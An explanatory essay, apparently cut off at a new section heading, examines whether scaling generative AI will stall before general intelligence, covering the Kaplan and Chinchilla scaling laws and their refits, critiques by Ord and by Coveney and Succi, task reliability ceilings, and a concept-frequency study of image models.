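# Will current generative AI models stall before general intelligence, and which architectures might do better?

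## What the plateau argument claims

Generative artificial intelligence systems produce text, images, sound or video resembling the material they learned from. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Since about 2020, developers have improved these systems largely by using bigger networks, more data and more computation. People disagree on whether this approach will lead to general intelligence, which is roughly the ability to do, or learn to do, about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. According to the plateau argument, progress will stall well before that point because each further improvement in prediction requires far more data and computation than the last. The usual reply is that this argument covers only the techniques people know today, and that a new method or architecture could change the result.

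### How training works

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model takes in a run of tokens and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the text runs "the kettle began to" and the next word is "boil". If the model gave "boil" a probability of one half, its surprise (the negative logarithm of that probability, to base 2) is 1 bit. At one eighth it is 3 bits. The average surprise over a long stretch of text is the loss:

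$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss.

Training lowers the loss by changing the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large model has billions of them. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would have made the right tokens more probable, and adjusts it slightly in that direction. Most current language models use a network design called the transformer, in which each position in the text draws information from other positions through a mechanism called attention.

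Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb for transformers is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best balance, and concluded that the large models of that time had been trained on too little text for their size.

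This first and broadest stage is pre-training. It produces a model that continues text plausibly but is a poor assistant, so developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs are scored and its parameters are adjusted to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The score may reflect which of two answers people preferred. In reasoning training, the model works through intermediate steps, and the score reflects whether it reached the correct answer to a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem. Once in use, a model can also use more compute on a hard question (inference compute) by writing out more steps, and it can call on tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter.

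### Four things people call architecture

Strictly, the architecture is the design of the network, including whether it is a transformer and, if so, whether it uses every parameter for every token (a dense model) or only a selected portion (a mixture of experts). The training objective is the quantity that training optimizes, such as next-token loss or, for many image generators, the error in removing noise from a corrupted image. The data are what the model learns from. The training method is the procedure, including the order of the stages and whether the model learns from fixed text or its own attempts. Objective and method overlap somewhat, since reinforcement learning changes both, but researchers can change any one of the four and leave most of the rest alone.

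Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone may download), has examples of each kind of change. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes dense and mixture-of-experts versions, which differ in network design. A related model, NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*, has the same size label as the Gemma 4 mixture of experts, about 26 billion parameters with some 4 billion active at a time, but it generates text by diffusion, which requires a different training objective.

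The four are much harder to tell apart after the fact. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Google reports 42.4 for the older Gemma 3 27B and 84.3 for Gemma 4 31B. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 29.1 to 80.0. Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, points out that Google ran the older model without a thinking mode, which Gemma 4 has, and that the comparison cannot separate the effects of design, data, pre-training and later training. The scores therefore don't show whether a new architecture caused the jump.

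### From early doubts to 2024

For decades, sceptics thought neural networks hardly worked at all. *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie 2026) recounts that Marvin Minsky of MIT criticised them fiercely and that even Geoffrey Hinton, one of their chief advocates, suspected his side lacked the right algorithms. Hinton later decided that "it was mainly a question of scale". The turning point came in 2012, when he and two students entered AlexNet, a neural network running on two graphics chips, in an image-recognition contest. It made 40 percent fewer errors than the best conventional rival. MacKenzie cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the compute behind leading models has since grown four- to fivefold a year. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI reported that language models improved smoothly with parameters, data and compute, and that it saw no sign of this trend changing. Formulas fitted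 to such trends are known as scaling laws.

After that, scepticism was unfashionable. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning was hitting a wall. He said that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever, much like the long trend of improvement in computer chips. Marcus recalls in Fortune (2025) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, publicly ridiculed him for this. LeCun later came to share some of the doubt, and by June 2024 the newsletter AI Snake Oil was listing him with Marcus among the researchers who had made the sceptical case.

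The popular form of the argument dates from spring 2024, when Computerphile, a YouTube channel on computer science, released a video in which Mike Pound of the University of Nottingham discussed a new study. The video's question is also the title of a New Savanna blog post, *Has Generative AI Already Peaked?* (2024), which shows that the video was out by 9 May. The study, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), found that steady gains on a concept took exponentially more examples of it. It tested models that label, match or generate images, but no chatbots, while the video's question covered all of generative AI. A French news channel reported the story within days. In its notice of that report, the University of Nottingham described the worry as being about progress "without a major breakthrough" in the underlying models, a qualification people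 tend to omit when they retell the argument.

Industry opinion shifted some months later. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in December 2024 that most insiders had expected model scaling to continue for the foreseeable future until three news reports appeared back to back that November. By December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the two students behind AlexNet, was comparing data to a fossil fuel and telling audiences that the field had reached "peak data".

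### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Prediction improves ever more slowly as resources grow.
2. Resources are bounded.
3. General intelligence needs more than those bounds can buy.
4. No technique within reach changes the first three enough.

A toy formula helps show what each premise does. Let the quality of a model be $Q = a\log_{10}R$, where $R$ stands for resources and $a$ is a constant. Each increase of $a$ in quality then takes ten times the resources. Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and MacKenzie remarks that the "little word" *log* should give readers pause because it means diminishing returns. So Altman, a leading believer in scale, accepts something very close to the first premise, and the dispute is mostly about the other three.

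Suppose that general intelligence lies ten steps above today's models, that each step takes a tenfold increase in resources, and that the world can supply enough for only four. Progress would then stall before general intelligence. If quality instead rose in proportion to resources, ten thousand times the resources would produce ten thousand times the quality, and the shortfall would probably vanish. If resources were unlimited, even logarithmic progress would eventually reach general intelligence, because a logarithm has no upper limit. The distance of ten steps is also an assumption, since the curve does not determine it. If the distance were three steps, the available resources would be enough.

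AI Snake Oil offers one reason to think the distance is large, or even that this route cannot cross it. If language models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data, then adding data will stop helping once the data contain every task they ever will. The newsletter leans towards that view but calls the evidence incomplete. It concludes that there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone" will produce general intelligence, and that an unknown number of further inventions are still to come. This is a narrower claim than the plateau argument, and a person can accept it while rejecting the fourth premise outright.

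The fourth premise must rule out a long run of ordinary improvement as well as a breakthrough. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord observes that a year of better algorithms cuts the compute needed for a given quality by a factor of about three, but that the compute needed still grows exponentially with quality. He is right that the growth stays exponential, but the yearly reductions compound. In the toy case, the six missing steps require a million times more compute, and thirteen years of threefold reductions would cut the requirement by a factor of about 1.6 million. Perhaps the premise can rule out such a run, since it might slow down or depend on growing compute, but that needs a separate argument.

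### Three meanings of a plateau

People who say progress will plateau may mean that the loss will stop falling, that abilities will stop growing, or that further gains will stop being worth their price. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

A model's loss and its abilities can change independently. A model may lower its loss by getting better at spelling rare surnames, which hardly anyone would notice, or a developer may improve its arithmetic by attaching a calculator, without changing its loss. AI Snake Oil stresses that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, and that no comparable regularity covers the appearance of new abilities. Attempts to link loss to ability have had little data to work with. The blogger Dynomight, in *First principles on AI scaling*, fitted a curve from loss to scores on a broad set of tests using three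 models, and strongly warned readers not to trust it. Without a reliable link, it is hard for optimists to show that abilities will keep growing, or for sceptics to say where they will stop.

An economic plateau can occur without a technical limit. Chip makers stopped raising clock speeds in the 2000s because, according to AI Snake Oil, further increases had become too expensive and mostly pointless, since clock speed no longer limited overall performance.

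The invented figures below show a case in which only the economic claim is true. Each training run costs ten times as much as the last. The developer earns $200 million over a model's life for each additional percentage point of a large set of office tasks that the model can complete.

| Cost of run | Loss above the irreducible part | Tasks completed | Extra cost | Extra earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
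| $0.1 billion | 0.50 | 50% | – | – |
| $1 billion | 0.40 | 58% | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $10 billion | 0.32 | 65% | $9 billion | $1.4 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.26 | 71% | $90 billion | $1.2 billion |

The loss falls and the model completes more tasks at every row, but a developer who counts only these earnings stops after the second run. Where this kind of stall occurs depends on prices. If compute became ten times cheaper, the third run would be profitable but the fourth still would not. The same would be true if each point were worth $2 billion. The value of a point is also unlikely to be constant. MacKenzie suggests that developers continue despite diminishing returns partly because they expect the winner to take the whole market, in which case a very small lead could be worth a great deal.

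### What counts as a current model

The meaning of "current generative models will stall" depends on how much of the system "current generative models" covers. In the narrow reading, it covers only pre-training, in which larger networks are trained on more text and scored by next-token loss. Scaling laws describe this process, and Sutskever's remark about peak data is also about it. The broad reading covers the whole product, including reasoning training, inference compute and tools. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI credits the model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

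Both sides can confuse the two readings. A sceptic may conclude from evidence about pre-training that the products will stop improving. An optimist may cite a model that solved hard problems after reasoning training as proof that pre-training has not slowed, but the model's success doesn't show that. The premises also change with the reading. On the broad reading, the second premise has to cover limits on checkable problems and inference compute as well as human text. The fourth premise excludes fewer techniques, because some that a critic in 2024 could have called new are now part of the current model.

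AI laboratories disclose details of their current models unevenly. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions diverse datasets, filtering and reinforcement learning, but gives neither a network design nor a size. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows a form for the European Union's AI Act on which developers tick ranges. OpenAI ticked more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, and named three earlier GPT models as sources of synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI systems. The summary does not cover parameters or compute. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has the same boxes ticked for text and images. These are the highest ranges on the form, so it does not distinguish a model trained on 11 trillion tokens from one trained on 100 trillion.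 OpenAI has also disclosed that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, but total compute cannot be calculated without knowing how long they ran.

Anthropic's "Model architecture and training methodology" section for Claude Opus 4.7 covers pre-training and the later stages but does not describe the network. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) identifies that model as a transformer with a sparse mixture of experts, and its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) refers readers back to the earlier card. Developers of open-weight models have to make such details public. Google's *Gemma 4 31B* page, for example, lists 25.2 billion parameters for the mixture-of-experts version and explains how each layer looks up its own small description of every token. The common claim that OpenAI's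 and Anthropic's closed models are "still just transformers" is an inference from what Google and the open-weight developers publish. It is probably a good inference, but neither company's documents on these models confirm it.

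## How much prediction improves with scale

Experiments support the first premise, that prediction improves ever more slowly as resources grow. In these experiments, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record the loss of each. The same measurements give a very bleak or a fairly encouraging figure for the slowdown, depending on whether one counts the part of the loss that no model could remove.

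### The laws of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When one resource was scarce and the others plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the scarce one:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

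From here on, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $C$ is compute. Quantities with a subscript are fitted constants. Under a power law, multiplying the resource by a given factor always shrinks the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. When the researchers varied the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent.

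These formulas have no floor, so with enough resources the loss would fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this could not be right, since text is partly unpredictable, and wrote that the trends must level off at some point. They also noticed that two of their formulas collide. Their recipe for spending compute added data slowly, so the loss they predicted from compute eventually dropped below what that little data should allow. They put the collision at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, give or take a factor of ten in the resources, and conjectured that transformers might reach their best performance around there. (A nat is the unit of surprise when one uses natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Losses below are in nats unless another unit is given.)

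Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended growing the model and the text equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. The 2020 paper had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by comparing Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with Gopher, which used the same compute for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted every category of text better in a large and varied test collection. Equal growth also makes the collision between the 2020 data and compute formulas happen at a larger scale. If data grow with the square root of compute, the loss in the data formula falls with an exponent of 0.0475 on compute, almost the same as the 0.050 in the compute formula.

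Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The reported values are $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because it has seen a finite amount of text. $E$ is the irreducible loss. Nobody measures it directly. It is the level at which the fitted curve flattens out, well beyond the largest run in the experiment.

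### What later work changed

The two laws disagree partly because Kaplan and colleagues used the same training schedule for every run in their 2020 paper. The schedule sets how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink as a run goes on. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that a model measured partway through a run therefore predicted worse than it would have with a schedule that ended at that point. Kaplan and colleagues also left the table that converts tokens into numbers out of their parameter counts, and that table makes up a large share of a small model.

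The 2022 formula was also poorly fitted. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The constants reported in 2022 matched the dots poorly, and the reported margins of error were so narrow that Hoffmann's team would have needed over 600,000 runs to justify them, when it had probably done fewer than 500. A lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit raises the floor $E$ to 1.8172 and the exponents to $\alpha=0.3478$ and $\beta=0.3658$, with $A=482.01$ and $B=2085.43$.

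Correcting the constants strengthens the case for the law by removing an inconsistency. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the team's two other methods gave about 20, and Chinchilla was trained with about 20. The corrected constants also give about 20.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They refitted the formula under three readings of the counts, and the ratio stayed near 20 each time. When they deliberately added or subtracted a constant from every model's count, the exponent $\alpha$ ranged from 0.199 to 0.481 and the floor $E$ from 1.565 to 1.897. These distortions were extreme (the largest subtraction removed nearly all of the smallest model's parameters), and they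 reasonably conclude that developers can still rely on the law for planning. But the exponent and the floor are less certain than their two decimal places suggest.

Developers have since moved away from the 20-to-1 ratio for small models because it minimises only the cost of training. A company that will run a model billions of times would rather train a small one on more data than the ratio recommends, since a small model is cheaper to use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists Meta's Llama 3 8B at 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter.

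### A million times the compute, or half the gap

In his January 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord used the 2020 exponent for compute to calculate how much compute a given loss requires. If the loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, then the compute needed is proportional to $L^{-20}$, so halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ (about a million) times the compute. The 2020 chart shows the loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. By the same method, halving the loss takes roughly 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters. Ord remarks that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew with the 20th power of the quality they wanted.

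Under the 2022 formula, Chinchilla's penalty for finite size is $406.4/(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}$, or 0.083, and its penalty for finite text is $410.7/(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}$, or 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.937. Making both the model and the text ten times larger divides the penalties by $10^{0.34}$ and $10^{0.28}$ (about 2.2 and 1.9), which leaves 0.038 and 0.086. The table repeats this step twice more, far beyond the data the researchers fitted.

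| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss | Fall in loss | Loss above $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.937 | – | 0.247 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.814 | 6.3% | 0.124 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.752 | 3.4% | 0.062 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.722 | 1.8% | 0.032 |

Total loss improves even less than Ord's figure suggests. A millionfold increase in compute reduces it by 11%, whereas the 2020 formula predicted a reduction of half. Ord notices the same thing in the Chinchilla charts, where the curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line, and he interprets the bend as even poorer scaling. That is correct for total loss, but a constant floor would produce such a bend even if the loss above the floor followed a power law. In the table's last column, the gap between the loss and the floor roughly halves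 at each step and is 87% smaller by the bottom row.

Kaplan and colleagues gave a good reason to prefer the gap. If a string of random tokens were added to every passage in the test, every model's loss would rise by the same amount, because no model can predict random tokens. Any later improvement would then be a smaller percentage of the total loss, even though the models were as good as before. The percentage is therefore a poor way to judge how fast models are improving, and ordinary text already contains a lot of this randomness.

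The first step in the table can also be expressed with the exponential of the loss, which is loosely the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. That number falls from 6.9 to 6.1, or 12%. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the small reductions in loss add up, and the larger model gives the passage a probability about $10^{53}$ times higher. These figures all describe the same improvement, but none of them measures its value to a user, which depends on how loss relates to abilities.

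Unlike total loss, the gap depends on a floor that nobody has observed. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the same tenfold step lowers the loss from 1.974 to 1.886, a fall of 4.4%, and cuts the gap by 56%, so the gap still roughly halves. The estimated distance to the floor is less stable. Chinchilla is 0.247 above the floor on the original fit but only 0.157 above it on the corrected one. For the second row of the table, a model with ten times Chinchilla's size and ten times its text, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.814, which is impossible under the corrected fit because its floor is 1.817. Since two fits to largely the same runs disagree this much, the formulas give less support than they seem to for claims that today's models are close to the limit of prediction, or far from it.

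Ord does not conclude from his figure of a million that scaling was a mistake. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3, and each was plainly better than the last. Developers could afford those steps because early models were so cheap. Ord thinks the financial value of a model may rise much faster than any technical score. He describes the scaling laws as evidence of poor but predictable returns, which seems fair for total loss.

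### The comparison with scientific simulation

Coveney and Succi (2025), two physical scientists, interpret the exponents more harshly in *The wall confronting large language models*, comparing them with those that govern error in computer simulation. One standard method divides space into a grid and calculates at each point. Halving the spacing typically cuts the error to a quarter, but it takes eight times as many points in three dimensions and $2^d$ times as many in $d$ dimensions, so grids become useless when there are many dimensions. Researchers then turn to Monte Carlo methods, which sample at random. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, an exponent of 0.5, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times the work, which scientists already consider a lot of computation.

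For language models, Coveney and Succi adopt an exponent of 0.1, slightly higher than any in the 2020 paper. Cutting the error tenfold then takes $10^{10}$ times the resources. With the exponent of 0.05 for compute, it takes $10^{20}$ times. They conclude that raising these models to the reliability science demands is "intractable by any reasonable measure". They grant, however, that an exponent of 0.1 is remarkable for a problem with so many dimensions. They treat a text of 100 ten-letter words as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where a grid method would do far worse.

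The calculation assumes that loss is a kind of error, which Coveney and Succi themselves warn is not entirely correct. Zero error in a simulation means the right answer, but pushing a language model's loss too low can make the model worse, for example by overfitting, and slightly mispredicting the next word often has no consequences. They call the loss a "pseudo-metric" and say that a falling loss doesn't necessarily indicate success.

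This caution weakens their argument more than they allow. If a falling loss does not show that a model has succeeded, then a slow fall can't show that it has failed. Some loss also remains when a model makes no error. Suppose that half of all writers continue "the kettle began to" with "boil" and half with "whistle". A model that gives each word a probability of one half has made no error, but its loss on that token is 0.69 nats. A tenfold cut in Chinchilla's loss would bring it to 0.19, far below every estimate of the floor, so the ten billion figure is for a reduction that no model could achieve.

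Coveney and Succi argue that the difference between loss and error would disappear if models had to do quantitative scientific work. That may be true for calculations with a single right answer. But the relevant exponent would then have to be measured on such work, and theirs comes from predicting web pages. They also set aside reasoning models, saying only that systems built out of language models seem unlikely to escape the problem. Their paper makes a strong case against reaching scientific reliability by pre-training alone if error on scientific tasks falls as slowly as loss on text, but they do not show that it does.

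They define a wall as the point where additional resources make results worse. Their example is a derivative that a computer estimates from two nearby points. Moving the points closer together improves the estimate until rounding errors start to make it worse. Despite the paper's title, they describe language models as "wall-free, for now", and they consider the debate about walls fairly marginal compared with the resources each improvement requires.

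### Why some tasks saturate early

An average over all text hides large differences between kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss at 0.34 bits per byte on computer code and 0.71 on a collection of books, because code repeats itself more and has stricter rules. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, builds a theory on differences of this sort. He defines a reliability ceiling for each task:

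$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the correct output before anyone has seen the prompt, and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If the uncertainty is 10 bits and the prompt removes 8, the ceiling is 0.8. No model of any size or design can exceed it, because processing a prompt cannot add information that the prompt lacks. The same ceiling applies to a person who has only the prompt.

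Majumdar divides the missing information into two kinds. The first kind exists, and a user could supply it. For example, a model asked about a company's refund policy may fail without the policy document and succeed with it. The second kind has no fixed value, since no fact determines which of two good poems is the right answer to a request for a poem. Arithmetic and formal proof have a ceiling of 1, and factual questions can approach 1 with the right documents, but creative writing can't. The irreducible loss is therefore irreducible only for a given input, and a search engine or a longer prompt can lower it when a larger model can't.

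As evidence, Majumdar looked at benchmarks on which the top five models score almost the same, a sign that progress on that test has stopped. Those scores were near perfect on mathematics tests with exact checking, but well below that on most writing tests and on two sets of ambiguous questions. The pattern fits the theory, but there are other possible explanations, such as judges of writing never giving full marks. The ceiling also concerns agreement with a reference answer, and a model could write a superb story that doesn't resemble the reference at all. He acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceilings directly.

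His second explanation is that models write one token at a time, so an early mistake affects everything after it. He argues that mistakes spread less in code, because most tokens depend on their neighbours, while in a poem one wrong word can spoil the whole. This is plausible, and it would explain why checking the output as it appears helps with code. But his bounds allow reliability to decay exponentially with length in both cases, and they do not prove that it decays more slowly for code.

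A plateau on a single benchmark is therefore ambiguous evidence for the plateau argument, because it might mean either that scale has stopped helping or that the models already predict as well as anyone could from the prompts.

### Why the exponents are small

If the small exponents come from the nature of language, a new architecture will have them too, but if they come from the way transformers learn, a better learner might avoid them. Majumdar calls predicting the exponents from theory a central open problem, and the explanations proposed so far are hard to distinguish.

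Some explanations attribute the slow improvement to the number of dimensions in the data. Suppose someone predicts the temperature at any spot from the nearest thermometer, and the error grows with the distance. Halving the distance takes twice as many thermometers along a road and four times as many across a field. In 20 dimensions it would take $2^{20}$ times as many, about a million, as in Ord's calculation, and the exponent would be 1/20. Kaplan and colleagues mention, as a very rough interpretation, that the exponent may be the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data. Their data exponent would then imply about ten features, and the exponents of the 2022 formula, which has a floor, about three. Neither is a believable count of the features that matter in language, so the interpretation needs at least some refinement.

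Another explanation is that most of what remains to be learned is rare. In a toy version, language consists of separate patterns, and the pattern ranked $k$ has a frequency proportional to $1/k^{1+a}$. If a model learns a pattern after seeing it a few times, then after $D$ examples it has learned roughly the first $D^{1/(1+a)}$ patterns, and the combined frequency of the rest is proportional to $D^{-a/(1+a)}$. Lowering $a$ from 1 to 0.1 makes rare patterns a larger share of the language and reduces the exponent from 0.5 to 0.09, which is close to the 2020 value for data. Each successive pattern takes more text to learn and is useful less often.

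Majumdar develops a more general version, which breaks the dependencies between tokens into components and orders them by strength. In his derivation the data exponent is $(\mu-1)/\nu$, where $\nu$ measures how fast the components weaken and $\mu$ measures how concentrated the useful signal is in the strongest ones. He finds the corrected Chinchilla exponents consistent with a "moderately large" $\nu$. With his architectural factor set to 1, their point estimates give a $\nu$ of about 19, which would make the second component about 500,000 times weaker than the first. That large a drop is hard to believe of language. The exponents' margins of error are wide enough to allow a much gentler decline, so the check tests very little. Majumdar reports that Cagnetta and colleagues derived the data exponent by another route in 2026.

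Coveney and Succi look for an explanation in the network instead. They argue that a network that turned bell-shaped inputs into bell-shaped outputs could learn very little, so useful networks must produce distributions of other shapes, often with many extreme values. Averages over such distributions converge slowly. In their example, extreme values increase the number of samples needed for the same accuracy by a factor of 10,000. But the error still shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the exponent stays at 0.5 and the example does not explain an exponent of 0.1. They also say that false correlations multiply as a data set grows. This may be a more promising idea, but they do not derive an exponent from it.

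On balance, the explanations based on the data look stronger, and they would make small exponents hard to avoid for any system that learns by predicting text. They do not prove that the present values are the best possible. Hoffmann and colleagues compared their exponents with theoretical results for simpler cases, which suggest about 0.5 for both model size and data, and urged that future models and training methods try to raise them. If both exponents were 0.5, making the model and its training text ten times larger would cut the gap by 68% rather than by half.

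### What a power law implies

Under the 2022 formula, each tenfold increase in parameters and text removes about half of the remaining gap between a model's loss and the irreducible loss, so the curve never levels off above the irreducible loss. Getting within 0.01 nats of it would take about 50,000 times Chinchilla's parameters and 50,000 times its text, or about 2.5 billion times its compute. That is an absurd but finite amount, and nothing in the formula rules it out. Limits on text, chips and money might, and those belong to the second premise.

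Progress can also look steady from year to year while each added unit of compute brings much less improvement. If compute grows about fourfold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, it increases a hundredfold in a little over three years. The gap would then halve about every three years for as long as the spending kept up, even without better algorithms. If each new model used the same amount of compute as the last, the formula would predict no further improvement.

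As Marcus warned, the scaling law might not hold forever. The loss might level off early for a reason nobody has anticipated, or a new method might make it fall faster with scale. A sceptic who expects the loss to stall above the floor while resources keep growing is predicting that the scaling laws will break, and so cannot cite those laws as evidence that it will stall.

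## Rare concepts, finite text and the cost of compute

The study behind the popular plateau argument, by Udandarao and colleagues, examined how models perform on individual concepts, which an average loss hides. They asked whether image models can handle a concept "zero-shot", meaning without any examples of it in training, or only seem to because their training data contain nearly everything.

### The concept-frequency study

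The team took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted how often each appeared in five training sets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million captioned images. Most of the concepts were objects, scenes and activities, such as goldfish, abbeys and brushing teeth. A picture counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. Checking both was sensible because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the training set, the caption and picture had no concept in common.

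They tested 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP labels a picture by comparing it with a line such as "a photo of a goldfish" for each possible label and picking the closest match. The other 24 generate pictures from written prompts, and many are variants of Stable Diffusion.

Across all the training sets and kinds of task, each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency added about the same amount to performance. This is what "log-linear" means:

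$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f$$

Here $f$ is the number of training images that show the concept, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Suppose that $b$ is 10 percentage points, and that a model trained on 100 pictures of wormsnakes labels wormsnakes correctly 30% of the time. A thousand pictures would raise that to 40%, and reaching 80% would take ten million. If the first 100 came from a crawl of 400 million web images, a developer would have to collect 40 trillion images to reach 80% by enlarging the crawl, but only ten million by searching specifically for wormsnakes.

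More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the training sets, relative to the size of those sets. The sets came from different crawls, but a concept that was rare in one was usually rare in the others (correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.97).

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether frequency was only a proxy for similarity, since a common concept is more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test pictures from a set of 200 million and repeated the analysis on models trained on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply, but the log-linear trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic images and captions, in which the mix of concepts differed from the web's.

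The study's final test, "Let It Wag!", contains 130,000 pictures of the 290 rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Among the higher-capacity models, however, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as models improved. This result counts against citing the study as proof that scale can't help with rare concepts.

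The study has other limits as evidence for a general plateau. It compared common concepts with rare ones, but did not add pictures of one concept and retrain. Rare concepts may also be difficult for other reasons, as a wormsnake is hard to tell from other small brown snakes. The synthetic images weaken the link between how rare something is on the web and how often a model sees it, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The image generators had between 0.4 and 4.3 billion parameters, and their main result uses an automatic score for how attractive a picture is, although the team reports similar trends in human ratings. None of the 34 models was a large language model. The researchers did not claim that no technique could do better, and wrote that the key to zero-shot generalisation "remains to be found", which leaves the fourth premise open.

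### Does the same hold for language models?

Language models also depend on how often things appear in their training data. Udandarao and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this in question answering and arithmetic. Merullo (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied the effect inside the network. For some relations, one fixed linear operation turns the model's internal description of one item into that of its pair, such as France into Paris, and does the same for other countries and their capitals. How well this worked for a relation correlated strongly with how often the paired words had appeared together in the training text. The correlation was strong enough that Merullo could use measurements of the network to estimate how often a term had occurred in the training data, even for a different model trained on different text.

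That extends the frequency finding to language, but it doesn't establish the same exponential need for data. A language model can also apply knowledge from elsewhere to a concept it has barely seen. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tested this by withholding the number zero from a model about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and then adding between 1 and 1,024 training examples that contained it. Accuracy on problems involving zero rose quickly, and the model that had first trained on ordinary text (with zero filtered out) consistently needed fewer examples than one trained from scratch to reach the same accuracy. This is one concept in one small model, so it can't show how many examples rare concepts need in general, but it does suggest that the number depends on what else the model knows.

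A chatbot's user can also paste a field guide's entry on wormsnakes into the prompt. The CLIP tests supplied little more than the name.

### How much text there is

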